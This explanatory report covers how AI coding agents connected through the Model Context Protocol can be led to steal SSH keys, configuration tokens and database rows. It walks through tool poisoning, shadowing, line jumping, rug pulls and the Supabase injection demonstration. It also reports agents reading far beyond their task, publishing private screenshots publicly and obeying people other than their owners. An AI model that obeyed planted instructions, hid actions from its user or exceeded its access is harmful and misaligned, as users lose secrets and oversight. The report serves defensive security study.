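# Data theft through AI agents with access to files, SSH keys and databases, and the tool actions users do not see

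## How an AI agent uses tools, and what its user sees

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as reading files or running commands. Many developers run agents on the same machine that holds their login keys, passwords and databases, and connect the agents to tools written by strangers. Data theft through an agent happens when such a tool gets the agent to collect secrets and hand them over during an ordinary task. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a security company's warning to users of the code editor Cursor and similar programs, gives an example. A user asks Cursor's agent to add two numbers. Before calling an addition tool, the agent reads the user's private SSH key, which lets anyone who has it log in to remote computers as that user. The agent then passes the key to the tool along with the two numbers, while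 the screen shows the user an addition.

Coding agents routinely read files and call tools, and the theft in this example consists of those same steps. The attacker does not break into the machine or guess a password.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that treats some of that text as requests for action. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from general instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a few facts about the working environment and the user's message. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the program executes it, adds the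 output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single turn, from the user's message to the agent's reply, can contain hundreds of calls.

The model's context is the text it works from. Codex resends the whole context at every step, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows too long and the program replaces it with a shorter version. When a tool call reads a file, the contents enter the context as text, and the model can copy any part of the context into the arguments of a later call (the values an agent passes to a tool). A private key can therefore reach an outsider in two steps, first from the file into the context and then from the context into an argument.

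The user gets a closing message, which in Bolin's example is a single sentence reporting that the agent has added a file. The user can see what the agent did before that message only to the extent that the program displays it.

### Hosts, clients and servers

An agent's maker can build tools into it, as OpenAI does with the tool that lets Codex run commands. Tools from elsewhere usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The main software kits for building on MCP get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

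*Architecture overview*, the official developer guide to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), distinguishes the host, the client and the server. The host is the AI application the user works in, such as the editor Visual Studio Code or the chat program Claude Desktop. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's machine, like the server that gives an agent access to local files, or on a company's computers, like the one for the error-tracking service Sentry. The client is a connector inside the host, which creates one for each server. People often use "client" for the whole application, as Invariant Labs does with Cursor. This causes little confusion, since the user sees only one window.

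The host has most of the responsibility for safety. According to *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, the host enforces consent requirements, handles the user's authorisation decisions and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

That principle limits what a server can take for itself but does much less to limit what the model sends. The application fetches the tool lists of all connected servers and, as the Model Context Protocol guide explains, merges them into one registry for the model. Text from an unknown server is therefore in the same context as the tools for files, email or a database, and the model fills in the arguments for all of them. The user also cannot count on the agent's own restrictions to cover everything. Bolin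 notes that the sandbox in Codex, which enforces limits on the files and network addresses a program can reach, applies only to the built-in command tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

### One harmless call, from tool list to result

*Tools*, the chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs tool calls, includes an example tool that adds two numbers. The tool is named "calculate_sum" and has a three-word description and two required inputs, both numbers.

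The client first requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a natural-language description and a formal schema of the inputs. It may add a display title and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or can also delete it. The reply also specifies how long the client may keep the list before requesting it again, which is five minutes in the published examples. The list can change, and a server can notify clients that have subscribed to changes.

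The application then puts the definition of the sum tool into the model's context, along with the definitions from every other server. No tool has run yet, but the model has already received text from the server's author.

Suppose the user now asks for 17 plus 25. The model generates a call with the name of the tool and the two numbers as arguments. The application can then ask the user for permission or proceed without asking. The client sends the call to the server, which adds the numbers and returns "42" as text, and the client puts this result in the context. The model then runs again and writes the answer that the user reads.

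The server's author writes both the tool's description and its schema, which determines the fields the model has to fill in. An addition tool needs only two fields, but the one in the Invariant Labs example had a third for free text.

The model, the server and the user each get a different view of this exchange:

| | Model | MCP server | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Reads all of it | Supplies it | Sees what the application displays |
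| Conversation | Reads all of it | Receives only what the arguments carry | Takes part in it |
| Arguments | Writes them | Receives them in full | Sees what the application displays |
| Result | Reads it | Writes it | Sees what the application displays |

The application's designers choose which details of a tool call to hide from the user, and they do so before anyone knows what data a given call will carry. Hiding the details is harmless when a tool only adds two numbers, as few people want to read a schema for that, and a good interface leaves it out. The server may also supply some of the text that the user does see, because the specification provides the title field for that purpose. Annotations might at least warn the user that a tool reaches outside systems, but the protocol's maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026 that no client displayed them in its approval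 prompts.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were its user's instruction. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model follows the instruction instead of treating it as data.

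Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from data. He therefore doubts that developers will ever be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

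Models do get information about where text comes from, but that information is itself only more input. Codex, for instance, labels the items in its prompt with roles, and the system's instructions take priority over the developer's, which take priority over the user's. Model makers also train their models to respect such an order. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) concluded from measurements of models' internal states that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, and that style tends to prevail when it conflicts with the label.

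Two other studies look for the cause in the design of the models. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that an ordinary model converts instructions and data into numbers in the same way. It proposes rotating the numerical representation of data so that the two differ from the first step. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measures how far apart the internal states for instruction text and user text lie in a conventional model, Llama 3.1 8B. The statistical distance was about 0.61 at the start, rose to about 0.91 at layer 8, and then fell steadily through the later layers, closer to the model's output. These figures come from one small model, in a compressed version, so they illustrate the problem but do not establish how general it is. Together,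 the two studies suggest that the weakness comes from the way developers currently build models and that a different design might reduce it.

Where a text arrives does affect whether a model follows it, though. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights by putting the same malicious instructions in different places. In the five models trained specifically for agent work, an instruction succeeded 53.3% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 6.7% when it was in a tool's output. Nine of the ten models were more likely to follow the instructions in the description. These models are older than today's leading systems, and the researchers simulated the MCP messages without running real servers, so the percentages are weak evidence about any current product. The direction of the result makes sense, because a description tells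 the model what a tool does and when to use it, and a model that ignored descriptions would use tools poorly. This is a problem for anyone who connects outside tools, since whoever writes the server also writes the description.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol accept the general point. They write on the protocol's blog that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in a web page or email, and that annotations do not change this.

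### What the specification requires and what it recommends

If the model cannot be relied on to refuse, a person can still stop the call. The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, addresses this using capitalized words with fixed meanings, as many technical standards do. MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason.

The Model Context Protocol chapter on tools says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. Applications SHOULD make clear which tools they expose to the model, indicate when a tool runs and present confirmation prompts. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. They SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call, to guard against deliberate or accidental exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to someone outside. The chapter describes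 tools as "model-controlled" and lets developers choose any interface for user interaction.

The chapter uses MUST only for other requirements. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call them and clean up their outputs. The requirements on servers give no protection in the theft of the private key, because the server belongs to the attacker.

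The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification uses stronger language, stating that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the key words their special force only in capitals. The page also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, and recommends that developers build "robust consent and authorization flows". The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), has the same sentences, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the official list of changes since that version, has no entry on human approval.

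An application that runs every tool call without asking the user can therefore still conform to the standard. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) makes the stronger claim that MCP specifies no approval mechanism, which is fair if "mechanism" means something a developer has to implement. The study prints code from two chat applications, NextChat, which passes the model's call directly to the server, and ChatMCP, which holds the call until the user approves it.

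NextChat is closer to the norm, at least among open-source programs. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how 41 popular open-source applications and agent-building kits handle an ordinary MCP call under default settings. Thirty-two had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 kits. Seven asked the user first, among them Visual Studio Code and Gemini CLI. One of the other two decided from the tool's annotations, and one left the decision to a language model. Commercial products appear to require approval more often. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, the share of cases in which a destructive tool could run without any approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. For those seven, they relied on the makers' documentation and did not inspect the code.

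A server can also ask the user a question through the application, a feature called elicitation. Some server developers leave out their own confirmation step because they expect the application to ask. In the honest servers that Yao and colleagues studied, either the server or the application could in principle ask for confirmation. The developer of a server built to steal data has no reason to include that step, so the confirmation has to come from the application.

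When an application does ask the user, the specification gives little guidance on what the question should include. It recommends showing tool inputs but does not define how much of a long value must be visible or whether a summary is enough, so each developer decides separately.

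## What the agent can reach: files, SSH keys and databases

An operating system controls access to files mainly by user account. A coding agent usually runs under the developer's account, so it can open almost any file that the developer can. When the agent reads a private key, the operating system treats the read as the developer's own, whether the developer wanted the agent to read the key or a stranger's tool description led the agent to it.

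Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials.

Coding agents can do more than most chatbots. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that a chatbot's tools usually search, browse or perhaps send an email. A coding agent reads and writes arbitrary files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and calls any other tools the developer has installed.

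An MCP server on the developer's machine normally runs under the developer's account, so a malicious one could read the SSH keys without the agent's help. An attacker needs the agent when the server runs on another computer or is restricted from reading the files. Rashidi assumes an attacker who controls the tool definitions and results but cannot run code on the user's machine. Such an attacker can reach the files only through the agent.

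### Default permissions

An agent's maker can reduce the risk by having the agent ask the user before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs most shell commands, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). If the user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule in the project's settings, and matching commands run without a prompt in later sessions. The rule may cover a single exact command or a pattern, such as every command that starts the project's tests.

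The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex does not cover calls to MCP tools. Cursor and Claude Code both require the user to approve each MCP tool call, according to *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), a post by the database company Supabase about the risks of connecting agents to its product.

An approval prompt lets the user refuse a command, but it does not change what the account can open. An approved command runs with all the permissions that the account and any sandbox allow. If the prompt covers only shell commands, it will not appear when the agent reads a key with a separate tool for opening files.

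### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without its authority gets it to use that authority for them. The standard example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder, which also held the billing records. A customer who was allowed to use the compiler but not to change the billing records told it to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

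An agent is in the same position when it reads a private key because an attacker put that instruction in a tool description. The agent does what the attacker wants, using access that the user gave it.

This differs from malware, which is the attacker's own code running on the victim's machine. A scanner that looks for malicious programs will find only the agent, which the user installed on purpose. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing the AI Agent* that weaknesses of this kind, including agents that act beyond their caller's authority, show up only when someone interacts with the running agent, and that reading the source code does not generally reveal them.

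Access through the agent also differs from a stolen password, which lets an attacker log in as the user, often from an unfamiliar place, until the user changes it. An attacker who works through the agent never logs in, so changing a password doesn't stop the agent from following the next malicious instruction. But if the agent sends the attacker a private key, the attacker has a stolen credential and no longer needs the agent.

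Rashidi lists a 2026 confused deputy vulnerability in the MCP server for Kong Konnect, a commercial platform for managing the interfaces between programs. Malicious text that reached the model could make the server use the user's authority to send requests the user had not intended.

An attacker can misuse an agent's access without prompt injection. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking*, describes research by the security company Noma Labs on automated workflows with privileged access to internal data. An outsider could use that access with a plain request that contained no injected instruction. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a similar weakness in agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with these agents for two weeks and documented failures that included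 obeying people other than their owners and disclosing sensitive information. In such cases the agent does not check whether the person asking has any right to the answer, and a filter for hidden instructions would find none to block.

The s1ngularity attack falls between malware and a confused deputy attack. Attackers published poisoned versions of a software package containing a script that looked for an AI coding agent on each victim's machine. According to Docker, a container-software company, the script told any agent it found to search for secrets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* adds that the agent used the model's training and details of the particular machine to work out where secrets were likely to be. The script was already running on the victim's machine, so the agent mainly gave the attackers a search tool that could adapt to each computer. In the addition-tool example, by contrast,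 the attacker needs the agent to reach the file.

### What each kind of secret is worth

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer from the command line. A user who logs in with a key has two matching files, a public key that goes on the server and a private key that stays on the user's machine. At login, the SSH program uses the private key to sign data unique to that session, and the server checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper cannot intercept it. However, anyone with a copy of the private key file can produce a valid signature from any machine that can connect to the server.

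A thief who logs in to a server with a stolen SSH key can do whatever the user's account there allows. Developers also use SSH keys to exchange code with hosting services such as GitHub, so a stolen key may let the thief read and change private projects. An ordinary SSH key has no expiry date, so the owner has to notice the theft and remove the public key from every server that accepts it to shut the thief out.

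A passphrase encrypts the private key file. A thief who copies the file must guess the passphrase, but can do so on fast hardware with no limit on attempts, so the passphrase reliably protects the key only if it is long and random. It gives less protection against misuse on the user's own machine, because many developers let a helper program keep the unlocked key in memory to avoid retyping the passphrase. While the key is in memory, a command that the agent runs can log in through the helper without opening the key file. A hardware device that never releases the key prevents it from being copied.

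An MCP client's configuration file can give a thief more access than a single key. The file tells the client which servers to start, and developers often also use it to store the credentials those servers need for outside services. The security company Knostic reports that API tokens, which let a program use an online service, are common in Claude Desktop's configuration files, and that MCP's own documentation shows credentials stored there as plain text. Someone who copies the file may get into every service it lists. The tokens also work on other machines, according to NHIMG, a group concerned with credentials that belong to software, and the thief may keep access for as long as the tokens used to renew it remain valid.

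GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages. It verified that 2,117 of them, about one in eleven, were valid. The count does not measure how many secrets are on private machines, but it shows that many developers keep working credentials in such files.

Programs read many of their settings from environment variables, which are named values they receive when they start. Developers often keep these in a file called .env in the project folder. The file may contain a database password, a key for a payment service and a token for sending email, all in plain text. Coding assistants read it along with the rest of the project, as the security company Endor Labs explains, and can copy a working token into new code. Developers usually set their version-control program not to publish the .env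 file, but this exclusion goes by file name, so it does not protect a token that the assistant has copied into another file.

Cloud keys give access to rented computers and storage. Depending on a key's permissions, a thief may be able to read or delete a company's stored data, or run machines at the company's expense. A token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, may let its holder publish an altered version of a package that other people then install. Existing malware gives some idea of which secrets thieves want. Sonar, a maker of code-analysis tools, examined a family of attacks that search for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths. The targets include AWS credentials, the folder for SSH keys, npm settings, database logins and cryptocurrency wallets.

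An agent can also save secrets in new places. When Claude Code saves an approved command word for word, it saves any password in the command too. The Hacker News reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the settings file that stores these commands, and about 1.1% of them held at least one secret. Those copies contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, though one company confirmed that its key had been live. The secrets were exposed without an attack, and deleting the file from a project leaves them in its version history.

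Unpublished source code may be a company's main product, and a thief can search it at leisure for security flaws and for passwords written into it. Unlike a stolen key, which the company can replace within minutes of discovering the theft, stolen code cannot be taken back.

The last target is the conversation. Rashidi notes that a coding agent's session may include tokens that the user pasted in earlier for an unrelated task. The session also includes the contents of files the agent has already opened. The agent can pass this material to a malicious tool without reading anything new, so a rule against further file access does not prevent the theft.

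### Databases and roles

A database that runs on another computer controls access through its own accounts rather than through file permissions. PostgreSQL, which Supabase uses, calls these accounts roles. A program connects with a credential for a particular role, and that role determines which tables the program may read and which it may change. The role's permissions are the same whether the query comes from a person, an ordinary program or an agent, and regardless of what the user asked for.

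Many applications keep all their customers' data in the same tables, so they need finer control, which row-level security provides. The developer writes a rule for a table, for instance that customers may see only their own orders, and the database applies it to every query. If a shop has 10,000 orders and one customer placed four of them, a query for all orders under that customer's identity returns only those four.

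Some jobs, such as billing and administration, need access to all the rows, so PostgreSQL lets an administrator exempt a role from row-level rules. Supabase provides an exempt role named service_role. The same query for all orders returns 10,000 rows when sent under that role. An agent connected with that role receives every row that matches its query, and only the model's judgement keeps the query narrow.

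Credentials for such roles also appear in instruction files, in which developers tell an agent how to work on a project. *The New .env*, by the security company Radware, describes leaks of secrets including service_role tokens and logins for live databases, with passwords, in these files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through an instruction file, the credential appeared in none of the project's other documentation.

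### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an outsider could use an agent's database role. Willison (2025) summarises the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. In the demonstration, a company keeps its customers' support messages in a Supabase database, and one of its developers connects Cursor to the database through Supabase's MCP server under service_role.

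The attacker is a customer with no special access who files a support ticket. In the ticket, the attacker instructs the coding agent to read a private table of integration tokens, the credentials that connect the company's systems to other services, and to add the table's contents to the ticket as a new message.

Later the developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent queries the table of support messages, which brings the attacker's text into its context. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it runs a second query on the table of tokens. The database returns every row, because service_role bypasses the row-level rules. The agent then writes the tokens into the support messages table, and the attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

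The server and its tool descriptions were not malicious in this case. The instruction arrived as data, in a field that any customer could fill in. The attacker could submit it and read the tokens through the support system, so the attack required neither access to the developer's machine nor a separate server to receive the tokens. Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". He writes that most attacks of this type need several MCP servers to provide all three, but Supabase's server provided them alone.

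Supabase published a response in September 2025, stating that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It also rejected the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying that the rules remain fully enforced, although a server may run with higher privilege, as it did in the demonstration. The database did apply its rules correctly, but they exempt the role the agent used, so they could not protect the tokens.

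Supabase conceded that its safeguards had fallen short. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and tested them on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with using models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now mainly advises keeping agents away from production data (the live data of real customers) and connecting them to development copies or anonymised data instead.

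The setup of the demonstration is realistic for the many people who build software with AI, have no security team and develop directly on their live database, although one respondent had at first wanted to object that a security team would never have approved it. To follow the advice to use a separate copy, these people would have to change how they work. Supabase also planned a version of the server that would use a project's existing permissions and row-level rules. This would address the problem of the role that is exempt from those rules, because an agent that queries as an ordinary user gets only that user's rows.

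A quicker remedy is a read-only mode, in which the server runs queries as a database user that cannot change anything. Supabase's documentation recommends this mode, but the user has to switch it on in the server's address. In the demonstration, it would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket but not from reading them, and another connected tool might still have sent them out. Willison considers the risk enormous even in read-only mode, and Supabase also calls prompt injection the main concern in that mode.

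### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can expose secrets even when nobody is trying to steal them. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported such a case in November. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find a configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. It repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the exposed secrets included production passwords and human-resources tokens. TechRadar tagged the story with a product from the security company NordLayer, so a vendor with something to sell may be behind the account. A single case also cannot show how often this happens.

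The assistant had the same access as an agent under attack and also read far more than its task required, but no outsider told it which valuable file to take or where to send it. An accidental leak like this exposes whatever the agent comes across, possibly in a place where nobody looks. The owner still has to replace the passwords, because a secret that enters the context of a remotely hosted model has already left the machine.

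A small experiment suggests that agents commonly read more than they need to. The blogger Roleke planted realistic secrets in six software projects and asked several coding agents to look around the code and help with setup. By his count, every agent leaked at least one secret in each project on every run. In one project, the agents leaked only about one secret on average, perhaps because the secrets were spread over several files. The request encouraged the agents to open configuration files, so the result may not apply to other tasks.

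Okta's *Phishing the agent* describes a test in which an agent sent its entire store of passwords, keys and tokens to a website. The company's researchers had told it to fill in an enquiry form for a fictitious pie business, and it put the secrets in the email field. They had chosen a small model without the usual safety training, so the test shows what an agent's access makes possible but little about how mainstream products behave.

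In the best-documented accidental leak, developers had asked their agents to show how a change looked before and after, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a proposed change. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes how the agents instead created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, some showing customer billing records and an internal payments console. In 93% of the cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a check of the company's own account would miss it.

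These agents used their owners' GitHub access to publish material the owners had meant to keep private. A defence that looks for malicious instructions would have found none here or in the code review. Limiting what an agent can read and where it can publish reduces the damage from accidents as well as theft.

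## How a tool description can give the agent orders

An attacker who wants a particular file has to get the agent to open it and put the contents where the attacker can collect them. One way is to write instructions for this into a tool's description. Invariant Labs named this technique "tool poisoning" in April 2025. The term covers prompt injection anywhere in a tool's metadata, meaning the information a server supplies about the tool, not its code or results.

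MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a tool description. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), the software that runs agents copies the description, the explanation of each input field and the tool's results word for word into the model's context. The model uses the description to plan, the field explanations to fill in arguments, and the results to decide what to do next. Rashidi adds that a field's default value and list of permitted values also guide the model. A reviewer who reads only the main description can therefore miss an instruction elsewhere in the definition.

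### The addition tool

For its first experiment, Invariant Labs built a tool that takes two whole numbers and a spare free-text input. The description opens with the ordinary statement that the tool adds two numbers. In a longer passage marked as important, the researchers instruct the model to read Cursor's MCP configuration file before using the tool and to put the contents in the spare input. They tell the model that the tool will not work otherwise. They then ask for the user's private SSH key in the same way.

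According to the passage, the model should also explain to the user at length how addition works, and it should not mention the file because doing so might upset the user.

When the user asks for a sum, the agent selects the addition tool. Before calling it, the agent opens the two files, as the description requires, and copies their contents into the third argument. Cursor asks the user to confirm the call, but the dialog does not show the key. Once the user agrees, the call goes to the server, which returns the correct sum.

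The tool's code just adds the two numbers and ignores the third input. A real attacker would only have to save that input, since the server already has the key when the call arrives.

Legitimate servers also put conditions and background information in their tool descriptions. For example, the Model Context Protocol chapter on tools recommends that a shop's server state in a description how long it keeps an inactive shopping basket, so that the model can take this into account. The demand for a configuration file has the same form. To reject it, the model would have to detect that a tool for adding numbers does not need a private key.

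Invariant Labs showed successful runs in one program, Cursor, and did not report how often the attack failed. The experiment explains the mechanism and proves that the theft was possible with the software of spring 2025, but it is not enough to estimate the risk today.

### Changing how the agent uses another tool

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another addition tool. In the addition tool's description, they falsely claimed that every email had to go to one particular address for technical reasons, and that the system would find the real recipient in the body of the message. They warned that entering the real recipient in the usual place would make the application crash and lose all its data. They again told the model not to mention any of this.

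When the user asked for an email to a named person, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing". The attack works even if the agent never calls the addition tool, so the malicious server may not appear in the log of the agent's actions. The only trace in the log was the wrong address in the email call's arguments. The trusted server could not detect the attack, because it received a valid request to send a message.

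MCP keeps servers apart, but their tool descriptions share the model's context. Trail of Bits, a security company, argues in *Jumping the line* that this defeats the separation, because the model can follow one server's instructions when using another server's tools. The company tested a description that claimed the user's computer ran an unusual operating system, in fact an invented one, that required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix was a real command that let anyone with an account on the computer read and change the user's files. Claude Desktop and the other applications in the test added it to commands they ran through other tools.

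Trail of Bits chose the name "line jumping" because a tool's description influences the model before the user has a tool call to approve or refuse. A blog post on the same problem, Embrace The Red's *MCP*, demonstrates it harmlessly with a tool that displays a message of the day. The tool's description also instructed the model to tell a pirate joke and then not use the tool. Claude told the joke and never called the tool. The post reports a similar result in ChatGPT through an older way of connecting tools, so the weakness affects any system that puts tool descriptions from outsiders into the model's prompt, not just MCP.

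A tool description by itself can change only what the model writes. The agent still has to call a tool to open a file or send a message, and if the application requires approval, the user will see a request first. But the request will be for the email tool, which the user trusts and has just asked the agent to use.

A server can also interfere with another server by offering a tool with the same name. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, tool names should be unique within a server, and applications should have a way to distinguish tools from different servers that share a name. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the United States National Security Agency, warns that clients often lack strict rules for this, so a call can reach the wrong tool.

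### Malicious code, injected results and rug pulls

Unlike the addition tool, a tool with malicious code may have an entirely honest description while its program steals data. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, an attacker can get such code onto a user's machine by hiding it in a server that people download or by putting a harmful start-up command in a client's configuration. The code runs with whatever access the server has and does not depend on a model following instructions. An expert may find it by inspecting the program, but inspecting the addition tool's program would reveal only correct code for adding numbers.

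Injected text in a tool's result reaches the model only after the agent has called the tool. In the Supabase demonstration, the text came from a support ticket, and the server that delivered it was not malicious. Checking who made the server does not help here, because anyone who can write to the data can plant an instruction. Only someone who controls a tool's definition can poison its description. The description is in the context during every task, and in tests by Syed and Yasaei, the models trained for agent work followed instructions placed there far more often than the same text in a result.

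In a rug pull, the attacker offers a legitimate tool, waits for the user to approve it, and then changes it. The term usually refers to a change in the tool's definition. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, uses it more broadly to include servers that change their code, switch to a compromised software component or move to an address the attacker controls, as well as a series of small changes that each look harmless. The broader usage can mislead people about detection, because a client that compares the new description with the approved one will detect a changed description but not new code behind an unchanged one.

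Attackers can combine these methods. The NSA guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool at installation and replaced the tool's description after the second use. The new description made the client hand over WhatsApp messages without the user's knowledge or approval. A careful check at installation would have found nothing, and the WhatsApp server never changed.

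### Why a change does not trigger a new approval

Legitimate servers also change their tools. A participant in *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, mentions servers that offer only a login tool at first and add the rest once the user has logged in. MCP therefore lets servers notify clients that have subscribed to changes, and Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids sending the notice to any other client. The notice reports only that the list of tools has changed, not which tool or how. The client then requests the list again and receives the new definitions.

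The notice lets the client keep its stored copy of the list up to date. Rashidi points out that the protocol neither requires nor suggests that the client ask the user to approve a changed definition again. A client can fetch the new text and put it straight into the model's context.

A malicious server can also omit the notice. Clients may request the list at any time, and one that follows the five-minute limit in the published examples will pick up a poisoned description through a routine request within minutes of the change.

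The July 2026 revision of MCP added no requirement for renewed approval. According to the official list of changes, it forbids servers to vary their list of tools from one connection to another. The MCP chapter on tools also forbids changing the list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, which seems to rule out the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. But a server can ignore these rules. The rules also allow a server to vary its list according to the credentials in the request, for instance to show people only the tools they have permission to use. An attacker could use this to show a security reviewer a harmless description and a customer a poisoned one.

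An application can ask users to approve a tool again when its definition changes, though the protocol does not require this. *MCP-38* says that current clients do not alert users to such changes, while the NSA guidance says only that changes to a trusted server can often take effect without approval.

### The invoice example

In *Securing AI agents*, a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) works through a rug pull in a company's finance department. The department has built an agent that helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent connects to a database of approved suppliers, the department's email and an outside company's MCP server, which checks suppliers' bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server without a separate security review.

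Later a developer at the outside company publishes an update. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now has a passage hidden among its formatting advice. In it, the attacker instructs the agent to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the next request for a check, supposedly for fraud detection. If the company's settings do not require a new approval for changed descriptions, the new text takes effect at once. Microsoft calls this "silent re-trust" and says it depends on configuration. That account fits the NSA's cautious wording better than the claim that clients never alert anyone does.

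An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the server the summary along with the bank details. The server replies that the details are valid and passes the summary to the attacker, while the analyst sees an ordinary answer.

Each step is within the agent's permissions. The company has approved the tool, the database query runs with the analyst's own access rights, and the outgoing call goes to a server the company permits. A control that checks these actions one at a time would find no violation. To detect the theft, it would have to connect a question about one supplier with thirty invoices being sent out. Microsoft advises companies to review changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions.

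The example is an illustration, and the post names no victim. It says such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but gives no cases or count. Most of the remedies it recommends are Microsoft products.

### When the attacker needs the agent

In the invoice example, the attacker depends on the agent because the outside server cannot read the finance department's database. That dependence is less clear with the addition tool, since a server on the user's own machine can normally open the SSH key without help. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and the official software kits do not try to protect a client from it.

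The objection is correct for a key on the same disk. A few lines of code would read the file more reliably than a model, which may refuse or make a mistake, and no approval dialog would appear. The agent gives the attacker no extra access in this case, and a harmless description does not make the server safe to install. The attacker might still prefer the agent to avoid notice, because an unfamiliar program that opens SSH keys looks more suspicious than a coding agent that opens files all day.

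The agent does extend the attacker's reach when it has access to something that the server lacks:

| What the attacker wants | Local server with the user's full access | Local server in a sandbox | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key on the user's disk | Can read it directly | Needs the agent | Needs the agent |
| Data behind another tool, such as email | Needs the agent, unless it finds a usable credential | Needs the agent | Needs the agent |
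| Current conversation | Needs the agent, unless it finds a saved copy | Needs the agent | Needs the agent |

A remote server cannot read the user's disk, but the user only adds its address and installs no program, so a scan of the machine will find nothing new.

A sandbox also limits which files a local server can read, for instance by letting it open only one folder. But the model still receives the server's description, and the agent may run outside the sandbox with access to everything else. Confining the server therefore stops its malicious code from reading an SSH key, but an attacker could still use the description to instruct the agent to read it.

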